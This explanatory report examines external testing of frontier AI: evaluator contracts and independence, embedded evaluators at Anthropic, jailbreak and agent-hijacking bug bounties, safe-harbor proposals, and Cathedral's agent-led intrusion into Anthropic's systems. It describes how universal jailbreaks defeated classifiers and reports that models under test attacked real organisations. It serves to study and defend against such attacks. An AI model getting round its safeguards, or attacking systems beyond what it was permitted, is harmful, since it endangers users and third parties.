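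The agreement defines confidential information broadly. It includes the terms of the contract, what the tester produces under it, and any model that the public does not have on the planned publication date, along with that model's outputs. Each saved version counts separately, so the release of a finished model does not free a tester to describe what went wrong in an earlier version. A helpful-only model, which developers don't release, stays confidential for as long as OpenAI keeps it in-house.

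These clauses would let OpenAI hold back an embarrassing report, and outsiders might never learn of it, because the tester could not freely discuss the findings or the contract. But OpenAI has allowed some unflattering results to be published. SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra describes a fault in versions that were never released. If SecureBio works under similar terms, OpenAI must have approved the disclosure.

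Another excerpt, which refers to the tester as a researcher, is less restrictive. Most information stops being confidential after two years, but trade secrets stay protected. The researcher can include results from a publicly available version in noncommercial research without OpenAI's approval. The researcher may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

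OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money, free or discounted use of its models, or both. It says the compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money on principle.

### What Anthropic, Google and METR say about theirs

METR is one of the organisations that refuse funding from AI companies. It says it has never accepted any, and it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Most of its income comes from foundations and individuals. UK AISI is also a donor, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance.

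Developers have reason to care how a tester keeps secrets. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

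Until recently, most outside testers saw a model only through an external interface, and only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing cannot catch problems that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, or show whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere it uses the model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as an employee. It was preparing to become such an evaluator itself, so it stood to gain. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, reaches much the same view and recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

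In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators. By mid-October it had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

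The first large test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

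This arrangement is better for the public than the one in OpenAI's excerpts, because readers at least know that something is missing, but they still cannot check the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

Google has described how it works with outside testers but has not quoted its contracts. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it said that it paid these groups for their time and that they chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently. The groups tested the model without access to its inner workings.

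### Who pays, and who else profits

When payment never depends on results, a tester earns the same fee whatever it finds. The tester may still worry about the next contract, especially with so few customers. The public argument over this grew as the developers expanded outside testing in autumn 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the field's science and independence, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

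Accenture's work for Anthropic is the clearest case of overlapping business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture has staff who rely on the tool, and a harsh report could damage its relationship with Anthropic.

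Anthropic conceded part of the objection. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and that it was paying because neither source existed yet. It also said outside evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for the safety of its models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but it is also Anthropic's biggest coding customer, so it is hard to see how it fully meets that standard.

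METR has no such contract to lose, but critics question its independence too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any powers METR has.

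The objection about powers is the hardest to answer. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and its website lists only 25 technical staff besides its leadership. Those staff also have other companies to study. The objection about friendships is weaker, since almost anyone who understands frontier models well enough to assess them will know people who build them. METR discloses the ties, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to report any conflict it cannot remove. Well before the Anthropic arrangement, METR also wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

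Firms that sell defences have another reason to skew their results, because alarming findings help sell their products. Lakera sells both attacks and filters, and Apollo publishes warnings about agents while promoting a tool to monitor them. Gray Swan's position is more awkward because it also publishes rankings. In December 2026 it added prompt injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of its own line of hardened models. It was therefore grading its own product alongside other companies'. In the same update, Gray Swan credited Meta, which also makes AI models, on the cheating benchmark.

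Gray Swan has close links to OpenAI as well. It tested GPT-6 Astra for the company, and Gray Swan's J. Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the paper on the 2025 contest, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. These links don't show that Gray Swan tilted the rankings towards OpenAI. Google DeepMind supported the 2025 contest too, and one of its models came last for cheating.

Gray Swan responds to such doubts by being open about its method. It publishes every result along with an independence policy, and invites people to report errors. It also hides the models' names from attackers in its contests. But it keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and outsiders therefore cannot rerun the tests to check the scores. Results from a rival tester on the same models would help outsiders judge whether the scores are right.

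A developer can also end a tester's independence by buying it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose tools other companies use to test applications built on models from OpenAI and its competitors. The tools may work as well as before, but a customer comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's would be using a test owned by OpenAI.

### Testing the company's own systems

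Most of the testing described so far covers how a model behaves. A developer also needs a traditional red team that tries to break into its offices, staff accounts and servers, to find weaknesses that would let a thief copy the model's weights. A thief who had the weights could get around the jailbreak defenses by retraining the model to remove its refusals and running it without the classifiers.

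On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing such an exercise with Cathedral, a security startup. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. A successful attack would expose a hole in OpenAI's security and might show how good its models are at hacking. Unlike a jailbreak test, the exercise would not show whether the models refuse dangerous requests from the public.

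The terms are like a hired model tester's in that the client chooses the firm and controls access. OpenAI's announcement quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, as saying that OpenAI is "setting an important example". Cathedral may still do the work well despite praising its client before starting, but outsiders will have little to judge the work by unless OpenAI or Cathedral publishes what the researchers find.

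Four days later, OpenAI announced work with another firm, Hacktron, to test whether its systems stay secure when they connect to outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). Cathedral's researchers had recently shown that such connections are a weak point by using third-party software to get into Anthropic's business systems.

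## How do bug bounties for AI safety work?

People who don't work for a developer or a testing firm can still earn money by breaking a model's safeguards, usually through a bug bounty. Software companies have long paid outsiders this way for finding ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets a stranger read a private database. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google alone paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. AI developers run these bounties too, and they have added others, with different rules, for jailbreaks and hijacked agents.

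OpenAI left model safety out of its first bounty in 2023, arguing that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. An engineer can repair a faulty line of code and check that the repair worked, but a jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, so blocking one version of it may leave others working. It is also unclear when a chatbot's bad answer counts as a "bug". The newer bounties address this by giving researchers a definite task, such as getting the model to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions.

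### From application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms of its bounty for universal jailbreaks, which runs on the bounty platform HackerOne. Anthropic reviews researchers' applications as they arrive, and HackerOne sends invitations to those accepted. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement and open an account on Anthropic's developer console with an email address from HackerOne. The address presumably helps Anthropic tell authorised attacks from real ones.

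Anthropic then gives the researchers free access to a test version of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. They may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Anthropic also gives them a secret set of harmful questions about biology, and they try to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Because everyone works on the same questions, Anthropic can compare their jailbreaks.

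Participants can submit a report at any time. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade the model's answers for detail and accuracy, and pays on a sliding scale. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic alone decides whether the answers contain enough harmful information to qualify for a reward.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that Claude writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. To fix a new kind of attack, Anthropic can revise the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, rather than issue an ordinary software patch. The bounty's rules set no deadline for this and do not let participants publish the jailbreak afterwards. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss the jailbreaks (even fixed ones), the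 questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants. Anthropic may keep, share and publish the data they submit indefinitely.

HackerOne supplies the accounts and the channel for reports, while Anthropic decides whom to admit, how to grade reports, what to pay and what to fix. OpenAI divides the work on its Safety Bug Bounty in a similar way. Reports arrive through Bugcrowd, another platform, but OpenAI's own staff triage them, sorting them by whether they are genuine and how serious they are. Google runs its bounties itself, and its security engineers do the triage.

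### Two attempts on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic started testing its classifiers through bug bounties in 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited experienced researchers to apply for early access to unreleased safeguards and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

In the test that followed, participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of the classifiers. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. A filter that blocks a lot of ordinary chemistry is more likely to block the dangerous kind too, so the result did not show that a usable version could do as well.

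The second test was open to the public. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, together spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions.

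The classifiers withstood attacks for five days. Over the next two days, four participants passed all eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes them as teams. A pair of researchers won the prize for the universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entry borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and extra help from its finder on the last question. The other two winners used several different jailbreaks.

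Some conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. On the other hand, participants had only a week, and there was no prize for the first two days.

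The results of the two tests are not that far apart, even though the first looks like a success and the second like a failure. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at an average rate of one for every 3,700 hours of work, a 3,000-hour test would find none about 44% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the tests used different questions and conditions, but a system that somebody could break with another few hundred hours of work might easily have passed the first test.

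The challenge also showed how much can depend on the grading. Claude graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. One wrong grade could still matter a great deal, because $20,000 depended on the last question. Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level and got stuck on the eighth.

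### A larger reward for a narrower target

Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 that May for another invitation-only round, which tested an unreleased version of the classifiers attached to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found in public, such as on social media, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats.

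By May 2026 the bounty had become a continuous programme with a top reward of $35,000, but its scope had narrowed. The 2024 announcement offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cybersecurity. The May 2025 round dropped cybersecurity, and under the 2026 rules, the main programme accepts only jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

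The earlier rounds tested safeguards before release, when a bad result could still delay them. The continuous programme mainly tests safeguards already protecting a public model, so criminals could have been using any universal jailbreak that researchers find. Anthropic still runs occasional rounds on classifiers it hopes to launch. A permanent bounty lets a researcher with a new idea report it straight away.

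### Was the 2025 challenge good value?

Anthropic paid $55,000 for the February 2025 challenge. This covered the two advertised prizes and an unadvertised $25,000 for the other two winners. The total averages about $162 for each of the 339 participants, or just under $15 per hour of work. The four winning teams received an average of $13,750, and the other 335 or so people received nothing.

Even the $162 average may be too high. Anthropic's chart of the results shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out everyone who tried that level and failed. Including them would lower the average.

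If a professional red-teamer costs $100 an hour, including overheads, 3,700 hours would cost $370,000, nearly seven times the $55,000 Anthropic paid in prizes. This comparison overstates the bounty's value, because participants must have spent many of those hours independently trying the same ideas. For $55,000, Anthropic could have hired one professional for 550 hours, or about 14 weeks, and a good one might have found the universal jailbreak in that time. Anthropic also had to pay for the computing power behind 300,000 chat interactions, and for staff to run the contest and check the results.

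A bounty shifts the risk of failure to the researchers. In the 2024 test, nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the developer owed nothing for one but still got thousands of hours of testing. These terms are unattractive to researchers who need a steady income, so participants are likely to be people who have other jobs, enjoy the puzzle, or are confident of winning. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest was even less generous, with prizes averaging about $90 per contestant.

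The best evidence on whether bigger rewards produce better findings comes from bounties for ordinary security flaws. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the top rewards in one of its main bounties, after barely changing them since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the bugs reported before and after the increase. The programme received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%. They could not show conclusively that the higher rewards caused this overall rise, but the number of high-value bugs clearly went up. Experienced researchers shifted to more serious flaws, and a small number of very productive newcomers joined.

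The same may be true of jailbreaks. In both the 2025 challenge and Gray Swan's contests, a few people produced most of the results, so offering a reward large enough to attract them could be more useful than attracting a large crowd. But jailbreak hunters also face the risk that a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model doesn't exist, or would take far longer to find than the reward justifies.

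A researcher could also sell the jailbreak to somebody else. Brokers buy conventional software flaws, so a company setting rewards for those flaws has some idea of what other buyers pay. Reliable prices for universal jailbreaks are much harder to find, so it is difficult to judge whether $35,000 would outbid a criminal. Many finders do not sell at all. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, observes that many jailbreaks end up on social media, where they bring the finder attention and are available to everyone.

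### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI partly changed its mind about safety bounties. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March that it would pay for some safety problems that do not count as security flaws. The programme covers AI agents that attackers can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans or other controls on misuse. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for problems outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", a condition that recalls its 2023 objection.

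Bug bounties suit agent hijacking better than jailbreaks, because a hijacking has a clear victim and a clear event, such as a leak of the victim's data. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time. Without some threshold, its staff could spend days trying to reproduce an accident. But 50% is a high threshold. If a criminal sent the same malicious email to 1,000 people with AI agents, a 20% success rate would produce 200 victims, yet the programme's rules would not oblige OpenAI to pay for a report of that attack.

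OpenAI's bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks offered up to $7,500 at launch, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To get the maximum reward, a researcher must report a severe and consistently reproducible problem and recommend clear steps to deal with it.

OpenAI handles jailbreaks for biological weapons separately and in private. It invited researchers to attack ChatGPT Agent with ten questions about biology and chemistry, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated those terms for GPT-5. The jailbreak also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation, so the programme tested the monitoring as well as the model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions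 to five and kept the same top prize.

In July 2026 OpenAI made these campaigns a permanent programme, doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and said the programme would cover its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement and work through a dedicated platform.

OpenAI's largest bounties are for security vulnerabilities in its software rather than AI safety problems. In November 2026 the company raised the maximum security payout to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The $100,000 limit dates from 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical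 Vulnerabilities*. Bonuses for good reports and for researchers who keep contributing bring the maximum to $172,000. The 2026 increase was steeper lower down the scale, where the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

| Bounty | What it pays for | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $35,000 (May 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
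| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | $7,500 (at launch) | The public |
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | The public |

Paying more for security flaws makes practical sense. A good report isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can use it, so an engineer can write a fix and test it. The worst flaws could expose many customers at once. OpenAI mentioned the bounty changes in the same post as its planned exercise with Cathedral, which suggests it saw both as part of strengthening its own defences. But the gap in payments is hard to justify for hijacked agents. An attack that makes people's agents hand over their email could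 do as much damage as a conventional data breach, yet the maximum bounty for the conventional breach is about 23 times as large. OpenAI can move reports between the two programmes, so a researcher's payment may depend heavily on which team takes the case.

### Google and Microsoft

Google draws a similar line between security and content. It defines four categories of prompt attack and pays for three of them through its Vulnerability Reward Program, according to Longpre and colleagues. It sends reports about prohibited content, which would include many jailbreaks, to other channels. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for each kind of flaw, and reviewers adjust the payment based on factors such as the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid $17 million in total bounties in 2025. That is far more than Anthropic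 has paid through its jailbreak challenges.

Wang and colleagues note that Microsoft has also launched an AI bounty programme in recent years. The company has since extended its bounties to flaws in third-party code, which matters because AI products often depend on software from several suppliers.

All these separate channels can confuse the people meant to use them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. One system's form had 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had seven. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

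### Secrecy after the fix

Anthropic's security bounty gives researchers more freedom to disclose their findings than its jailbreak bounty does. Under the security bounty's May 2026 rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities once they have agreed the timing with the company. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, and offers a safe harbor for good-faith research. The jailbreak bounty's rules require jailbreaks to stay secret even after they are fixed.

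Secrecy makes more sense for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A retrained classifier may stop the reported jailbreak but miss a similar one, which attackers could find more easily if they had the original. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with a pathogen, the harm could be enormous.

That argument justifies keeping a jailbreak from the public, but not from other developers. Many of the attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 contest also worked on other models. If a participant in Anthropic's bounty noticed that a jailbreak also worked on Gemini, they would need Anthropic's permission to tell Google under the rules as written. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI partly to address this kind of problem. It lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google collaborated on it. But a researcher whose nondisclosure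 agreement forbids sharing would still need the developer's consent.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a fix worked. A security researcher has complained that a jailbreak still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it "resolved", according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of the researcher's article in *IEEE Spectrum*. In July, the researcher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had described seven jailbreaks, two of which affected Claude. The jailbreaks produced, among other things, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. The researcher retried one with the same prompts shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, and says the company did not respond to reports that it still worked.

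This is only the researcher's account, and there are innocent explanations, such as a fix that might have worked at first but stopped working in a later model. But the complaint is specific enough for Anthropic to answer, and the public heard about it only because the researcher was free to speak. A participant in the private bounty would have needed Anthropic's permission to mention the same finding.

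### The developer as judge

Anthropic decides alone what its bounty pays, and OpenAI also sets awards at its discretion. Both have an incentive to be strict, because accepting a universal jailbreak means paying for it and in effect admitting that a safeguard failed. In the 2025 challenge, Anthropic had to judge whether jailbreaks of its own classifiers were universal or borderline.

In that case the company was generous, paying two winners who were not entitled to a prize and publishing its reasons. Fairness is also in its own interest, because skilled researchers talk to one another and can work elsewhere. That incentive is weaker when a nondisclosure agreement prevents them from comparing the details of their cases.

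An outside judge would need to see the secret questions and the dangerous answers. That obstacle is real but can be overcome, because bodies such as UK AISI and SecureBio already handle such material when they test models before release. An easier improvement would be for developers to publish how many reports they receive, how many they accept and how much they pay, which would not help an attacker.

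The bounties concentrate on biological weapons, which is sensible when money and expert graders are scarce, because a successful attack could kill very many people. But a long period without a payout provides no evidence about how well safeguards work against hacking, chemical weapons or fraud. A jailbreak that works on only one dangerous question may also earn little or nothing, although one good answer may be all a criminal needs. Researchers can still email such findings to Anthropic, but they may not be paid.

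### Reports written by AI

Anyone can now use a chatbot to write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, which makes public bounties harder to run. Even before this became common, most reports to Google's bounty led to no bug, and someone still had to read them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private programmes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a paper on measures against spam, notes that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026, Bugcrowd changed its policies to deal with "AI-slop" submissions, and the platform Cantina introduced deposits for researchers who submit reports.

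Anthropic's security bounty does not ban AI use, but researchers must confirm every flaw and supply a working demonstration. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. This seems better than a ban, since current models find many real vulnerabilities. Invented reports are less of a problem for the jailbreak bounties, because they admit only selected applicants and staff can test a supposed jailbreak on the question set. Checking whether the biology in the model's answers is accurate takes longer and may need a specialist.

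Measures against spam can also keep out good researchers. A deposit or an application form is a minor nuisance to someone with a record of successful reports, but it may put off a talented beginner.

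## What may outside testers do, and who answers when a test goes wrong?

A bounty participant has the developer's written permission to attack a model. People who investigate a flaw without being asked usually have no permission, so the developer can close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. Disputes can still arise when the developer has given permission. In October 2026, Anthropic accused a startup of breaking the rules of its bounty programme while getting into Anthropic's business systems. Authorised tests can also harm outsiders. Earlier that year, models under test attacked real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

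### What an uninvited tester risks

The most likely penalty for outside testers is an account ban. Developers' terms of service generally forbid users to get around safeguards, and Anthropic's usage policy requires the company's permission for jailbreaking. A developer can enforce these terms with a ban, without going to court. The film artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account after he got the image generator to reproduce frames from well-known films. A ban also stops researchers from checking whether the developer has fixed the flaw they found. A developer could also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that a few jailbreaks had cost it much money.

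The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second offence narrowly. It held that a police officer who took money to look up a number plate in a work database had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, someone who types forbidden requests into a chatbot from their own account is probably not hacking it. But the Court left open whether limits written only in a contract could count. The risk is greater for someone who opens a new account after a ban, or whose test of an AI agent reaches another person's files.

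In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. This does not bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue under the act if its losses reach $5,000. The policy also covers only work on security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a model gives racist answers or bad medical advice may not qualify.

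Outside testers also face a risk under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and the current set includes one for good-faith security research that runs until October 2027. In 2024 researchers asked for another exemption to cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it and the Librarian refused. The Office thought the researchers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption could not remove.

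The legal risk to someone who only types prompts is fairly small, but few students or freelancers could afford to test that in court. A developer can also invoke its terms of use in a dispute unrelated to testing. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with prompts that broke the company's terms. The newspaper replied that it had only used ChatGPT to look for evidence of infringement.

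### The safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one for AI, with legal and technical parts, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal when it came out that March.

The legal half is a developer's promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows ordinary rules for reporting vulnerabilities, such as giving the developer time to respond and leaving other people's data alone. Software companies had made similar promises for years, but usually only for research on security flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted developers to cover research on bias, misinformation and other harms too. Developers would not have to vet anyone in advance, because protection would depend on how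 the researcher behaved.

The technical half deals with account bans, which a promise not to sue does not prevent. It is harder to design because a developer's monitoring cannot easily distinguish a researcher asking about nerve agents from a criminal asking the same thing. The paper suggests that developers let a trusted outsider, such as a university, decide which researchers get protected accounts, or at least explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal. Developers already ran access programmes for researchers, but they chose the participants themselves and could leave out their critics.

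A researcher with a safe harbor still needs somewhere to send the findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that would record the system and version tested, how to reproduce the problem, how often it occurs and whom it could harm. The paper also calls for every developer of general-purpose AI to accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with a safe harbor for the people who send them. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it concerned, because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in its rivals' models and in products built on them.

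One of their examples shows how disclosure can work when everybody behaves well. In 2023 a team got ChatGPT to reproduce passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. The researchers told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing. They had no assurance that the company would welcome the report, so they relied on its goodwill.

### What the industry has adopted

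OpenAI saw a draft of the 2024 proposal and widened its safe harbor to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for its customers to adopt. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, agrees not to sue researchers, waives terms of service that would hinder their work, and supports them if somebody else takes action against them. The protection covers only systems the company owns or controls.

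On 7 May 2026 Anthropic closed its channel for reporting vulnerabilities and directed all new reports to its security bounty, which has its own safe harbor. It is unclear how well that safe harbor, or the rules of the separate jailbreak bounty, would protect someone who jailbreaks the ordinary version of Claude without joining.

FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form described earlier, puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice. The technical half of the safe harbor has progressed less, because developers alone still decide whom to ban and whom to reinstate. They have an understandable reason to keep that power, since a criminal with a protected account could work undisturbed. Allowing outside appeals against bans would carry much less risk, because the account could stay closed during the review.

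A good reporting system does not guarantee that anybody fixes the flaw. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 25 November 2026) describes the security firm Alt Security's work on software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but not for many of the dozens it had reported privately. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the firm may have waited for them before naming the flaws. Because many companies build on the standard, a report to Anthropic alone would not have reached them all.

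### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Its founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. *The Washington Post* first reported the story on 26 October, after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report.

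Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral said they needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including customers' contact details. It said they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or its models' weights. According to the company, they had first spent several days trying unsuccessfully to break into its own software.

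Both sides accept that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bounty programme, but they disagree about whether it kept to the rules. Anthropic says Cathedral broke them by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it followed good research practice and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. These statements do not quite contradict each other, because a researcher could look at very little data and still leave some of it out of the report. To settle the matter, somebody independent would have to compare Anthropic's logs with Cathedral's record of what its agents did.

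Cathedral and Anthropic also give different accounts of detection. Cathedral's draft described a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It told federal officials, found no sign that anyone else had used the weaknesses, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed repairs. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s report, gives these details. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who read the draft at the newspaper's request, thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

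Cathedral had plenty to gain from a dramatic finding. Investors had recently valued it at $1.4 billion, three federal agencies had signed contracts with it, and OpenAI announced its own exercise with the company a week after the story broke. Anthropic had a reason to shift attention from its own security to Cathedral's conduct. Since Anthropic admits the intrusion, the finding is hard to dismiss. The charge that Cathedral broke a rule rests on Anthropic's word, and the published accounts do not identify the rule.

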